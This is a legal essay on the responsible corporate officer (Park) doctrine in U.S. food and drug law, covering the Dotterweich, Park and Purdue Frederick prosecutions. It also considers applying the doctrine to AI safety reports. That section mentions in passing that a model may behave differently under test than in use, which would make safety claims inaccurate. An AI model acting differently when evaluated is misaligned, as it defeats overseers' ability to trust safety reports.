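# Responsible corporate officer liability in food and drug law, and its possible use for AI safety reports

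## Crimes without guilty knowledge in food and drug law

Under responsible corporate officer liability, a rule of American criminal law, a company executive is guilty of a crime when the company breaks certain health and safety laws and the executive had the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the executive took part in the violation or knew about it. The rule developed around the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 (FDCA), which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. Lawyers often call the rule the Park doctrine, after a 1975 Supreme Court decision. More recently, legislatures have begun to require companies that train the most capable AI models to report on the safety of those models, which raises the question of whether an executive should be criminally liable in the same way for a report that turns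 out to be wrong.

The rule departs from ordinary criminal law in two ways. It allows people to be convicted without proof of a guilty mind, and it can apply to them even when someone else packed the wrong pills or let mice into the warehouse.

### Guilty minds and other people's acts

Most crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. A woman who takes a stranger's umbrella, believing it is her own, is not guilty of theft. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Supreme Court in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), described this link between blame and intention as almost as instinctive as a child's "But I didn't mean to."

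Modern American statutes mostly use four grades of mens rea. The Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021) lists them, from most to least blameworthy, as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Justice Elena Kagan took their definitions from the Model Penal Code, and the American Law Institute (2021), the body of lawyers and judges behind the code, summarizes them. A person acts purposefully if he consciously desires a result, and knowingly if he is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not he desires it. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from accepted standards, and negligently if he does not notice the risk but a reasonable person would have.

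The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* illustrates negligence with the example of someone who bumps into a glass, which falls and hits a person below. The example also extends to the other mental states. Someone on a balcony who throws the glass at a neighbor acts with purpose. Someone who throws it into a packed crowd just to get rid of it acts with knowledge, even if he hopes it misses. Someone who sees people passing below and balances it on the railing anyway is reckless, and someone who leaves it there without considering who might be below is negligent.

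Strict liability requires even less than the lowest level on this scale. A driver who does 50 in a 30 zone is guilty of speeding even if her speedometer is broken and she sincerely believes she is doing 30. She is guilty even if a mechanic checked the speedometer that morning. Taking reasonable care would defeat a charge that required proof of negligence, but it makes no difference to guilt under strict liability.

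Vicarious liability holds one person responsible for another's act. If a pizza company's driver dents a parked car while making deliveries, the car's owner can collect from the company, however well it chose and trained her. That is a civil case, where money is at stake. Criminal law has been much slower to punish one person for what another did. Vicarious liability is independent of strict liability, since a speeding driver is strictly liable for her own act and a company may be vicariously liable for a driver who was plainly careless.

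The FDCA's misdemeanor seems to combine strict and vicarious liability. *The Crime of Doing Nothing* (Gurney, Shapiro and Mays, 2007), a commentary by three lawyers critical of the doctrine, calls the result "effectively strict, vicarious liability." The qualifier "effectively" matters because the Supreme Court has based the officer's guilt on the officer's own failure to prevent or correct the violation, though an executive who had never heard of the violation might not see the difference.

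### How public welfare offenses arose

Crimes without a guilty mind are older than the FDCA. In *Morissette*, Jackson traced them in American law to an 1849 Connecticut case, where the court held that a tavernkeeper could be guilty of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard without knowing that the buyer was one. In the 1860s, Massachusetts courts ruled that prosecutors did not have to prove that sellers of adulterated milk knew it was adulterated. Lawyers came to call such crimes public welfare offenses. These are regulatory crimes, usually with light penalties, that protect public health or safety and require no proof of a guilty mind. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable*, the category was small at first and covered such things as impure food and alcohol, building codes and traffic. The theory was that industrialization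 had spread harms too widely for private lawsuits to remedy.

Judges were uneasy about how severely the law could punish people who had not meant to break it. Benjamin Cardozo, then on New York's highest court, upheld penalties for landlords and employers who had unintentionally broken housing and labor regulations. In the labor case, decided in 1918, he noted that the fine was "moderate in amount" and expressly left open whether the state could also imprison people for such violations.

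In *United States v. Balint et al* (1922), a federal indictment charged the defendants with selling a derivative of opium and a derivative of coca leaves without the written order form that the Narcotic Act of 1914 required. The trial court threw out the indictment because it did not allege that the defendants knew what the substances were. The Supreme Court reversed in a short opinion by Chief Justice William Howard Taft, in a case where nobody appeared for the defendants. Taft read the act as requiring every dealer to find out "at his peril" whether his goods fell under it. He reasoned that Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers and had decided that the danger was worse. He supposed that Congress had also considered that sellers are in a position to find out what they are selling and that knowledge is hard to prove.

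The Narcotic Act at issue in *Balint* was formally a tax law, and Taft described its criminal penalty as a way to secure a written record of where the drugs went.

Thirty years later *Morissette* set a limit. In December 1948 Morissette, who collected scrap iron in winter, went deer hunting on land in Michigan that the Air Force used as a practice bombing range. In broad daylight, he loaded three tons of rusting bomb casings onto his truck, and he made $84 from them. When investigators came, he told them everything and said he had thought the casings were abandoned. The trial judge would not let the jury consider that belief. The court of appeals relied on *Balint* and upheld the conviction because Congress had not written an intent requirement into the offense.

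The Supreme Court disagreed. Theft had required intent for centuries, so when Congress enacts a theft statute without mentioning intent, judges should assume that intent is still required. New regulatory offenses have no such tradition, so when a statute creating one does not mention intent, judges may infer that it is not required. Jackson also faulted part of the reasoning in *Balint*, where Taft had said that Congress may drop the mental element if requiring it would obstruct the statute's purpose. Jackson observed that requiring intent would obstruct the purpose of any statute if one assumes that the purpose was to convict people without proof of intent.

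Jackson then gave several reasons for tolerating the exception. The injury from bad milk is the same whatever the seller intended. The accused can usually prevent the violation with no more care than society may reasonably expect of someone who took on that responsibility. Penalties are commonly small, and a conviction does little harm to the offender's reputation. He did not rank these reasons, and he declined to draw a precise line between crimes that require a mental element and crimes that do not.

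The first two reasons concern the danger and who controls it. The last two concern the consequences of a conviction, and they make the arrangement look fair, because the accused loses the protection of mens rea but does not stand to lose much else. If the penalties grow, or if conviction becomes a disgrace, the last two reasons no longer hold, and the justification depends on the first two alone. Another argument is based on notice. The Congressional Research Service explains that strict liability offenses generally involve dangerous things such as explosives and toxic substances, and that anyone who handles such things can expect regulation.

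### The two tiers of the FDCA

Congress put the FDCA's offenses in section 331 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21* and most of its penalties in section 333. (These are sections 301 and 303 in the Act's own numbering, as the FDA's *FD&C Act Chapter III* shows.) Section 331 lists the offenses in more than fifty lettered paragraphs. It opens by prohibiting certain acts "and the causing thereof," and the word "causing" lets prosecutors charge people who never touched the goods.

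The most important paragraph, (a), prohibits shipping adulterated or misbranded food, drugs, devices, tobacco products or cosmetics across state lines. Adulterated goods are, roughly, those that are contaminated, substandard, or made or stored in unsanitary conditions. Misbranding means selling a food, drug or device with false or misleading labeling, or in breach of certain labeling and reporting duties. The two definitions are certainly broad, and Gurney and colleagues, who have an interest in saying so, complain that they cover almost any conceivable error in making, labeling or marketing a product.

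Under section 333(a)(1) of the U.S. Code, any person who violates section 331 faces up to one year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. This misdemeanor provision does not mention intent, knowledge or care. Under section 333(a)(2), the offense becomes a felony, with a maximum of three years and $10,000, if the person acted with intent to defraud or mislead, or already had a final conviction under the section. The repeat offense requires no guilty mind either, so on the text of the statute, someone who unknowingly ships adulterated food, is convicted, and unknowingly does it again has committed a felony.

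Congress tended to require proof of knowledge or intent when it wanted long sentences. It set a maximum of ten years in prison for knowingly selling counterfeit drugs, and twenty for knowingly and intentionally adulterating a drug in certain ways that have a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. It also wrote exceptions into the misdemeanor. A dealer who received goods and passed them on in good faith escapes the penalty if he gives the FDA the supplier's name and the paperwork when asked. For some violations, a person who holds the supplier's signed guaranty that the goods are lawful also escapes it. These exceptions protect people who relied on a supplier, but none covers a manufacturer's executive merely because he took great care.

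Some members of Congress have wanted a default mens rea requirement for federal crimes whose statutes don't mention one. Opponents replied that blanket requirements could let corporate wrongdoers escape prosecution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea* (2021), no comprehensive bill had become law by then.

The fines in section 333 are misleadingly low because a general statute, section 3571 of Title 18, *Sentence of fine* (U.S. Code, 2011), sets higher maximums for nearly all federal crimes. These maximums replace any lower one in the law that defines the offense unless that law expressly exempts itself, and section 333(a) does not. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2024) gives the same amounts, and *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way*, an article by the food-industry lawyer Rebensdorf, applies them to the FDCA as follows.

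| Offense | Longest prison term | Fine in the FDCA | Maximum fine, individual | Maximum fine, organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor, no death | 1 year | $1,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Misdemeanor resulting in death | 1 year | $1,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Felony | 3 years | $10,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |

Instead of the fines in the table, a court may impose a fine of twice the gross gain from the offense or twice the gross loss to others, whichever is greater. The Department of Justice warns its prosecutors that a jury must first find the gain or loss beyond a reasonable doubt, or the defendant must admit it. For a company with a profitable product, this fine could far exceed every figure in the table.

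So the maximum fine for an individual's first misdemeanor is at least a hundred times what the FDCA provides. Congress overhauled federal fines in 1984 because, as Representative Peter Rodino put it in a statement that Rebensdorf quotes, white-collar criminals often saw a fine as "a cost of doing business." She also cites a commentator who thought the larger fines were meant as an alternative to prison. The FDCA's one-year prison term did not change. Rebensdorf writes that under the federal sentencing guidelines, a person with no criminal record starts with a range of zero to six months. That range assumes knowing or reckless conduct, so a judge may go lower if the person was only negligent, and may go higher if the offense created a substantial risk of injury or death.

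This is hard to reconcile with Jackson's account of public welfare offenses as carrying small penalties. One could still call a $100,000 fine small for the head of a large company, but it is harder to call a year in prison small, and Cardozo declined to endorse imprisonment for such offenses.

Several paragraphs of section 331 concern documents, and these are the closest to what a legislature might write for AI. Paragraph (e) makes it an offense to fail to keep certain records or make certain reports. Paragraph (q)(2) covers a required report on a medical device or tobacco product that is false or misleading in any material respect. Neither mentions knowledge, so on the text, a manufacturer that files a materially false device report in good faith has committed the misdemeanor. Other paragraphs do mention it. Paragraph (w) covers a "knowingly false" statement in records about certain imports.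 Paragraph (jj) prohibits knowingly submitting a false certification about a clinical trial, but it also prohibits submitting false or misleading trial information, without the word "knowingly". A legislature that wanted to copy the FDCA's treatment of false reports would therefore have to decide whether to require knowledge.

### What an AI safety submission is

In this report, an AI safety submission is any document on a model's risks, tests, safeguards or incidents that a frontier developer must by law file with an authority or publish. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, and statutes usually identify them by revenue and the computing power used in training. A submission might describe how the company plans to test for dangerous abilities, give the results of those tests before a release, or notify an authority of an incident.

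Some statements in an AI safety report are ordinary records. If a company writes that it ran a given test on a given date and that the model scored 12 percent, someone with access to the logs can check. But the company controls access to the logs, and usually to the model's inner workings too. An FDA inspector can find mouse droppings by walking through a warehouse, and can send a tablet to a laboratory to compare its contents with the label. An outsider has much less evidence to check the AI safety report against. Incidents are even harder to check, because an event inside the company's own systems may leave no trace that outsiders could notice. If no incident is reported, they may be unable to tell whether one occurred.

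Other statements would be hard to check even with full access. If a developer reports that its model cannot give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon, the evidence will be that testers tried to get such help and failed. But they used particular prompts and tools and made a limited number of attempts, and a more persistent or skillful tester might have succeeded. The model may also behave differently in a test than in use, and the company may change the model or its safeguards between the test and the release. A submission can therefore be wrong even if the company prepared it honestly and carefully. Sometimes it may be unclear what would make a submission wrong. For example, "the remaining risk is low" is a judgment, and two competent people can disagree about it after reading the same results.

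Under strict liability, prosecutors need not prove what the executive knew, so the case depends mostly on whether the document was inaccurate. Outsiders find that hard to establish, and insiders may not know either. Taft could assume that a drug seller had a way of finding out what he was selling, such as taking it to a chemist. There may be no comparable way to check a claim about what a model will never do.

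## Dotterweich and Park: the Supreme Court makes officers answerable

The FDCA's misdemeanor applies to "any person" who violates the act. When a company ships bad drugs, that phrase could mean only the company or also the people who run it. The Supreme Court decided in *Dotterweich* (1943), a case about two bottles of pills, that it covers at least some of those people. In *Park* (1975), a case about rodents in a grocery warehouse, the Court explained what prosecutors have to prove against them.

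### Two bottles from Buffalo

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to customers, including doctors who ordered by mail. Judge Swan set out these facts in the federal appeals case *United States v. Buffalo Pharmacal Co.* (1942).

In October 1939 the company sent a doctor in another state a bottle of 1,000 cascara tablets, a laxative, under the name "Hinkle." The official recipe for Hinkle pills issued that January no longer included strychnine. Although the company's label listed strychnine as an ingredient, the jury found the label misleading, on the theory that a buyer who saw the name would expect the official recipe. In January 1940 the company sent an out-of-state doctor a bottle of digitalis tablets, a heart medicine. Government chemists tested them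 in March and found less than half the strength stated on the label. The defense pointed out that digitalis weakens in poor storage, but some testimony suggested that the bottle had been stored properly.

Dotterweich had no personal connection with either shipment. He was in general charge of the business and had told his employees to fill doctors' orders. Prosecutors charged both him and the company. The jury convicted him on all three counts but could not agree about the company, a result Swan called unexplainable. The judge fined Dotterweich $500 on each count, suspended two of the three fines and put him on probation for 60 days.

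Two of the three appeals judges voted to throw out the conviction, largely because of how the act would treat a shipping clerk. The FDCA excuses a seller who has a guaranty from the supplier. A company can get one, but nobody would expect the clerk who packs the bottles to do so. If the clerk were a "person" under the act, his guilt would depend on whether his employer had obtained a guaranty. The two judges saw nothing in the statute that distinguished a clerk from a general manager, so they concluded that only the dealer itself could be guilty, unless someone ran a corporation as an extension of himself. Swan wrote the court's opinion, in which he explained this view and then disagreed with it. He thought the statute covered everyone who took part in a shipment, and that Congress had trusted prosecutors and juries not to go after clerks.

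### A "responsible share"

The Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Writing for the majority in *United States v. Dotterweich*, Justice Felix Frankfurter (1943) reasoned that a corporation can act only through individuals, and that the law had long treated everyone responsible for a misdemeanor as equally guilty. Dotterweich could therefore escape conviction only if individuals were immune whenever the "person" who broke the law was a corporation. Frankfurter rejected this immunity because it would protect even an officer who shipped bad drugs with intent to defraud, and such an officer had been punishable under the earlier Food and Drugs Act of 1906. Companies alone would then be fined, and according to a House committee, some manufacturers already regarded fines as little more than a license fee for an illegitimate business.

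Frankfurter held that guilt extends to everyone with a "responsible share" in carrying out the forbidden shipment, but he refused to say who they were. Even giving examples would be "too treacherous," he wrote, and attempting a formula would be "mischievous futility." He left the question to the good sense of prosecutors, the guidance of trial judges and the judgment of juries. So the clerk is probably safe, but only because officials are unlikely to pursue him.

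Frankfurter conceded that the rule could be hard on people who did not know they were doing wrong. But Congress had to choose who would bear the hardship, he thought, and it chose people who could at least inform themselves before joining in the trade, rather than a helpless public. The argument fits one of Dotterweich's two bottles better than the other. Anyone in the drug business could look up the current recipe for a Hinkle pill. It is less clear how a repacker would notice that a manufacturer's tablets were at half strength, although he could have had some tested or asked the manufacturer for a guaranty.

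Justice Frank Murphy, joined by three colleagues, objected that the conviction rested entirely on Dotterweich's job, since nobody had claimed that he knew of the shipments. Murphy mainly argued that Congress had to give clear warning before attaching the stigma of a crime to someone with no bad intention. The FDCA did not mention corporate officers, though Congress had mentioned them in the antitrust laws.

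His best evidence came from earlier drafts of the FDCA. They included a clause under which a company's violation was also the violation of any director, officer or agent who "authorized, ordered, or did" the acts. Congress dropped the clause before it passed the act, and Murphy thought it had done so deliberately. Frankfurter quoted a Senate report saying that the bill had become shorter without losing any effective provision, but this answers Murphy only partly at best, because even the deleted clause was narrower than the rule the Court adopted. The Senate committee had explained that the clause was not aimed at officers who merely authorize subordinates to perform lawful duties, if the subordinates then break the law on their own initiative. Telling employees to fill doctors' orders looks a lot like that, so Dotterweich might well have escaped liability under the deleted clause.

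Murphy also objected to the reliance on prosecutors, judges and juries. He argued that deciding who can be a criminal is the legislature's job and should not depend on the "variable attitudes and opinions" of the people who enforce the law.

### The Baltimore warehouse

In *United States v. Park*, Chief Justice Warren Burger (1975) recounts the government's prosecution of John Park, the president of Acme Markets, which then had about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. Park ran the company from Philadelphia. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about a warehouse in that city, where it had found rodent nesting, droppings and gnawed holes among bales of flour.

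In November and December 1971, FDA inspectors spent 12 days at Acme's warehouse in Baltimore. In the basement of one building they found rat and mouse droppings around the perimeter, gaps under the doors large enough to admit rodents, and broken windows. On the floor above, they counted thirty mouse pellets in a room where meat hung. At least twenty more lay beside bales of lime Jello, and a rodent had chewed a hole in one of the bales. In January 1972 the FDA wrote to Park again, complaining that such conditions had obviously lasted a long time and that the company had either failed to detect or ignored them. When inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found signs of rodents and some contaminated food.

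Prosecutors charged Acme and Park with five counts of letting food become adulterated, four from the first Baltimore inspection and one from the second. Acme pleaded guilty to all of them, and Park went to trial.

Park, the only defense witness, testified that Acme had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" who had their own staffs. When the January letter arrived, he asked the vice-president for legal affairs about it, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was investigating and would take corrective action. Park testified that he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. On cross-examination he conceded that he was responsible for sanitation in the company's "entire operation" and that the Baltimore findings showed the system "wasn't working perfectly." He also admitted that, apart from the division head, the same people had been responsible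 for sanitation in both cities. The prosecutor told the jury that Park's system had now failed three times.

The judge told the jurors that the main issue was whether Park's job gave him "authority and responsibility in the situation" behind the charges. He said they could convict Park even if Park had not taken part personally or consciously done wrong, but that Park's position as president did not require them to find him guilty. Park's lawyer complained that the instructions did not define a "responsible relationship." The judge replied that under *Dotterweich* he was not supposed to define it, and that he disagreed with *Dotterweich* but would follow it. The jury convicted Park on all five counts, and the judge fined him $250, or $50 per count.

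The appeals court ordered a new trial. It accepted that prosecutors did not have to prove awareness of wrongdoing, but thought they had to prove some kind of "wrongful action", such as gross negligence in carrying out corporate duties. The court thought the jurors might not have understood this requirement. It also held that the trial judge should have kept the 1970 letter about Philadelphia out of evidence.

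The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed on both points, by six votes to three, and reinstated the conviction. Burger acknowledged that parts of the instruction, read alone, might suggest that Park's title was enough to convict him. But he concluded that the whole instruction, in light of the trial, had directed the jurors to Park's authority over the conditions in the warehouse. The 1970 letter was admissible because Park had claimed that he could reasonably rely on his subordinates, and the letter had given him notice that he could not.

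Prosecutors did not have to prove that Park knew about the mice, but the jurors heard that the FDA had written to him twice before the March inspection. The case therefore involved an executive who had some warning. We don't know whether the jurors would have convicted him if he had received neither letter.

### What prosecutors must prove

The test that came out of *Park* has three elements:

1. A violation of the act occurred.
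2. The officer's position in the company gave the officer responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or to correct it promptly.
3. The officer failed to do so.

The government can prove the violation without convicting the company, as it did in Dotterweich's case. It also doesn't always have to prove that anything was wrong with the product. In *United States v. Gel Spice Co., Inc.*, a case about a Brooklyn spice importer, Judge McLaughlin (1984) ruled that food is adulterated if it is held in a warehouse unsanitary enough to create a reasonable possibility of contamination.

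Responsibility and authority must come from the officer's actual duties, and a title alone is not enough. The spice importer's president, Barry Engel, was in charge of sanitation, and his brother Andre, the vice-president, was in charge of sales. Prosecutors emphasized Andre's title and his presence at the warehouse during three of the four inspections. McLaughlin acquitted Andre because prosecutors had not proved that he had authority over sanitary conditions.

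The distinction is harder to draw for a president, who in some sense has authority over everything. After inspectors found rodents at a grocery supplier's warehouse in 1975, a magistrate convicted the company's president, Julian Leavitt, and two vice-presidents, but acquitted the warehouse sanitation officer. The magistrate wrote that he had found Leavitt guilty only because, under *Park*, a president's position made him liable. In *United States v. New England Grocers Supply Co.*, Chief Judge Caffrey (1980) reversed that conviction and told the magistrate to decide whether Leavitt had a responsible relationship to the violation. Caffrey admitted that the line between the two grounds was "arguably no wider than a corporate bylaw." He may have been thinking of Park's trial, where prosecutors had read the jury a bylaw giving the chief executive "general and active supervision" of the company's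 affairs.

The officer's failure is usually the easiest element to prove. According to Burger, the act imposes a duty to seek out and remedy violations, and "primarily" a duty to take measures that ensure they do not happen. An officer who waits for a subordinate to report violations has already neglected the duty to seek them out. If a violation happens that the officer had the power to prevent, the failure seems to follow almost automatically.

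### Strict about knowledge, disputed about care

People often call the rule strict liability, which is accurate as far as knowledge is concerned. Every justice in *Park*, including the dissenters, accepted that an officer can be guilty without knowing of any wrongdoing. Courts and scholars still dispute whether the officer must have been careless.

Burger's opinion can be read as requiring negligence or as not requiring it. He wrote that a responsible relationship to a violation implies "some measure of blameworthiness," and he borrowed a phrase from *Morissette* about punishing neglect where the law requires care. But he also demanded the "highest standard of foresight and vigilance," which sounds like more than reasonable care, and he let prosecutors make their case by showing that the officer had the authority to prevent the violation and did not prevent it. Suppose an executive sets up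 a sound inspection program and checks on it regularly, but an employee props a door open one night and mice get in. A jury would probably acquit her if it had to find negligence, but it might convict if it had to find only that she had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to do so.

Justice Potter Stewart, in dissent, agreed with the majority's test, which he called "the language of negligence," but objected that nobody had explained it to Park's jurors. He thought the instruction was circular because it told them to convict Park if they thought him accountable, and left them to decide what "accountable" meant. He would have required the trial judge to tell them that they had to find, beyond a reasonable doubt, conduct amounting at least to ordinary negligence. Stewart also thought the small fine was misleading, because the statute allows prison too, and a repeat offender could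 one day be imprisoned for years after an equally vague instruction.

If negligence is an element of the crime, as Stewart read the majority to say, it is hard to explain why the majority upheld a conviction by a jury that had never been asked about negligence. But if no fault is needed, it is hard to say what Burger meant by blameworthiness, unless he meant only that an officer is to blame for not using his power to stop a violation.

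Congress has had chances to settle the matter. Burger notes that the Senate voted in 1948 to limit criminal liability to violations committed willfully or through gross negligence, but a conference committee removed the change. Caffrey mentions that the Senate passed a bill in 1979 to make negligence the standard of liability. The senators presumably believed that the existing law was stricter, although their beliefs are weak evidence of what a 1938 statute means. Judges argued about the point again decades later in the DeCoster case.

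### The impossibility defense

Burger did set one limit. The act does not require what is "objectively impossible," so an officer can argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. The officer must raise this defense and offer some evidence for it. Prosecutors must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had that power.

Park's lawyer had not asked for an instruction on impossibility, so the Court did not have to decide whether Park deserved one, though it seemed doubtful. In a footnote, Burger was willing to assume that a president could not fully control daily conditions in 874 stores, but he saw no reason why Park could not prevent or promptly fix basic sanitation problems in 16 warehouses.

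The meaning of "powerless" was unclear, and Caffrey considered two interpretations in the grocery supplier's case. The defense might concern only the officer's power within the company, in which case it adds nothing, because prosecutors already have to prove that he had authority. Or it might cover an officer who had all the authority he needed and used "extraordinary care" but still could not prevent the violation. Caffrey chose the interpretation based on care, partly because the penalties for a second conviction were so severe. He returned the vice-presidents' cases to the magistrate too, because it was unclear whether the magistrate had held prosecutors to the right burden of proof.

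The government has argued for a much narrower defense. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Y. Hata & Company, Limited* (1976), it claimed that an officer is powerless only if he could not have stopped the violation even by suspending the company's food storage business. On that view, the defense would be nearly useless to a chief executive, who can almost always shut down the operation involved. The court did not decide the question because it thought the defendants would lose either way.

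Inspectors had found birds flying in and out of Hata's warehouse on Maui, perching on the sprinkler pipes and eating from bags of rice. The company and its president, Minoru Hata, had known about the birds since at least August 1971 and had tried various devices against them without complete success. By the inspections in May and June 1972, they were planning to enclose the food in a huge wire cage. They argued that they could not have built it yet because the materials had not arrived from the mainland. The Ninth Circuit replied that wire cages are not a new invention, and that someone with far less than the highest standard of foresight would have thought of one the previous August. It concluded that the trial judge had been right not to mention impossibility to the jury.

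On the same day, the same three judges decided *United States v. Starr*, a case about mice that had fled into a warehouse when a farmer plowed the field next door. Dean Starr, the company's secretary-treasurer, was responsible for running the warehouse. After the first inspection, another officer ordered the janitor to clean up while the FDA inspector looked on. A month later the inspector came back and found that the janitor had not done it. Starr argued that the plowing was a natural phenomenon and that the janitor had sabotaged the company. Judge Wright (1976) answered that anyone with a minimum of foresight would expect mice to leave a freshly plowed field. Wright also wrote that an officer has to "anticipate and counteract the shortcomings" of the people to whom he delegates, and Starr had admitted that he never checked whether the work was being done. The court upheld Starr's conviction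 and his fine of $200 a count.

*Starr* makes delegation alone a very weak defense. An officer may assign the work, but if it isn't done, he needs to show that he supervised it. Wright's opinion leaves room for a defense when an employee's misconduct was unforeseeable, but it does not treat a janitor's failure to follow orders as unforeseeable.

Barry Engel, the president of the spice importer, had a stronger defense than Starr. His company had a continuing rodent control program. It used DDT, which worked very well until the government banned it, then switched to bait, traps and glue boards. Between 1974 and 1979 it went through four exterminators, each of whom promised satisfactory results and came every week or two. Spices often arrive contaminated from abroad, so staff inspected incoming bags under a black light for traces of urine.

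Inspectors nevertheless found bad conditions on all four visits between 1976 and 1979, including decomposing rodents on the first and four live ones nesting in a bag of basil on the last. In July 1977 they found that a hole in a sliding door to the street, which an inspector had noticed in March, was still open. McLaughlin, who tried the case without a jury, convicted Engel on all ten counts. He ruled that a company cannot use the impossibility defense, and that Engel had not produced enough evidence to raise it. The company had passed an inspection in 1972, and its own photographs, taken shortly before the trial, showed a much cleaner warehouse, so it evidently could have kept the warehouse cleaner.

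We can learn little from these cases about how the defense would fare for an officer who had done everything possible, because Hata and Starr knew about their pests and moved too slowly, and Engel's company had left a hole in its door. But part of McLaughlin's reasoning would be a problem even for a careful officer. He treated the "shocking amount" of filth as evidence that Engel could not have taken extraordinary care, and if judges reason this way, a bad enough violation counts against the defense by itself.

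## The Purdue Frederick officers, 2007 to 2012

Dotterweich and Park each paid a few hundred dollars in fines. In 2007 federal prosecutors in western Virginia charged three executives of the Purdue Frederick Company, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, with the same misdemeanor. The men paid a total of $34.5 million, and the government later barred them from federal health care programs for 12 years.

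Purdue's conduct was also worse than Acme's, because its employees set out to mislead doctors, whereas Acme had carelessly let mice into its warehouse. Somebody at Purdue plainly had a guilty mind, and people still disagree about how far up the company knowledge of the deception went.

### What the company admitted

OxyContin is a slow-release form of oxycodone, an opioid with about the same potential for abuse as morphine. The *Agreed Statement of Facts* between Purdue and the prosecutors, attached to the plea agreements, describes how the company sold the drug. In early 1995, before OxyContin reached the market, Purdue obtained research from focus groups of forty doctors, which found that the drug's biggest drawback was its potential for abuse.

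Purdue had no clinical studies showing that OxyContin was less addictive, less likely to be abused or less likely to cause withdrawal than other painkillers. An FDA medical reviewer concluded that OxyContin worked about as well as ordinary oxycodone, with similar side effects, and would not have allowed Purdue to claim that it was better. But the FDA did approve a statement in the package insert that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug."

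The company admitted that from December 1995 to June 2001 certain supervisors and employees acted with intent to defraud or mislead. Sales representatives told some doctors that OxyContin gave no "buzz" and that they could use it to "weed out" addicts. The company also taught its representatives that abusers would find it hard to extract the oxycodone for injection. Its own study had found that an abuser could extract about 68 percent of the oxycodone from a tablet by crushing it, stirring it in water and drawing the solution through cotton.

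Some of the deception involved graphs. With an ordinary pill, the drug's level in the blood rises and falls, and Purdue wanted doctors to believe that OxyContin's steadier level meant less euphoria and so less abuse. In 1995 the company sent the FDA launch materials that promised fewer peaks and valleys than immediate-release oxycodone. FDA staff suggested that Purdue show the blood levels for both products if it wanted to compare them. Purdue replied that it had deleted the claim. In December 1998 a pharmacist working for Purdue taught the claim to its district sales managers anyway, using a graph that did not show the actual clinical data. From 1999 some new sales representatives drew their own graphs during training.

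Purdue's employees also helped write a journal article, published in March 2000, about a study of patients with osteoarthritis. It suggested that patients on low doses could stop taking OxyContin abruptly without withdrawal. A British affiliate had already sent Purdue a list of eight patients in the study with possible withdrawal symptoms, and a review in February 2001 listed eleven. The next month an employee asked whether to write up these findings or whether doing so would "add to the current negative press." A supervisor advised against writing them up. Between February and June 2001 the company gave its sales representatives another 10,615 copies of the article.

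Someone who checked each sentence of the article against the study's records might have found little to correct. The article reported two patients who had withdrawal symptoms at higher doses, and it may well have been true that no investigator had recorded a "withdrawal syndrome" during the planned breaks in treatment. But patients had reported nervousness, insomnia and other symptoms during those breaks, and Purdue kept distributing the article after it had a list of patients whose symptoms looked like withdrawal.

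In May 2007 the company pleaded guilty to felony misbranding and agreed to pay about $600 million. Chief Judge James Jones itemized the payments in *United States v. The Purdue Frederick Company*. The criminal fine was $500,000, the statutory maximum and less than a tenth of one percent of the total. The company also forfeited $276.1 million, paid $160 million to federal and state agencies for their civil claims, and set aside at least $130 million for private claims. In *Statement of John L. Brownlee*, John Brownlee (2007), the U.S. attorney whose office brought the case, put the total at 90 percent of Purdue's profit on OxyContin during the period of the offense.

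### Three misdemeanor pleas

Michael Friedman became chief operating officer in 1999 and chief executive in 2003. Howard Udell was the company's top lawyer, and Paul Goldenheim, a doctor, ran its medical and scientific work. Prosecutors charged each of them with misdemeanor misbranding, in Jones's words, "solely as responsible corporate officers," and all three pleaded guilty. They admitted having had the responsibility and authority to prevent the misbranding or correct it promptly. Because the company admitted the violation, their admission was enough to satisfy *Park*.

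The officers did not admit that they knew what the sales staff were doing. According to the *Agreed Statement of Facts*, they did not agree that they had personal knowledge "of all of the matters" in it, but they let the court rely on the company's account as a basis for their pleas. Taken literally, that wording could describe an officer who knew nothing or one who knew nearly everything. So the pleas do not establish that the three men were ignorant of the fraud, although people sometimes describe the men that way.

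Jones sentenced each officer to three years' probation and 400 hours of community service related to prescription drug abuse. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia's *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007) lists what each one paid:

| Officer | Criminal fine | Payment to Virginia's Medicaid fraud unit |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Friedman | $5,000 | $19 million |
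| Howard Udell | $5,000 | $8 million |
| Paul Goldenheim | $5,000 | $7.5 million |

In *Friedman v. Sebelius*, the officers' later appeal, Judge Ginsburg (2012) described the $34.5 million as pay from Purdue that the men had to give up. That is more accurate than Brownlee's statement to the Senate that the money was a criminal fine, since the ordinary maximum fine for this misdemeanor was $100,000.

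Brownlee gave his reasons for the deal when he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2007, eleven days after the sentencing. The investigation had taken over five years, with nearly 600 subpoenas, several million records and almost 300 interviews. The office that ran it had three prosecutors and two support staff. Under the sentencing guidelines the officers faced zero to six months in prison, and Brownlee thought it would be unusual to imprison people with no criminal record for a strict liability offense. He still expected the stigma of conviction to hurt them, and he expected the convictions to be a "strong warning" to executives at other drug companies, since prosecutors had rarely used this misdemeanor against executives for misbranding a drug.

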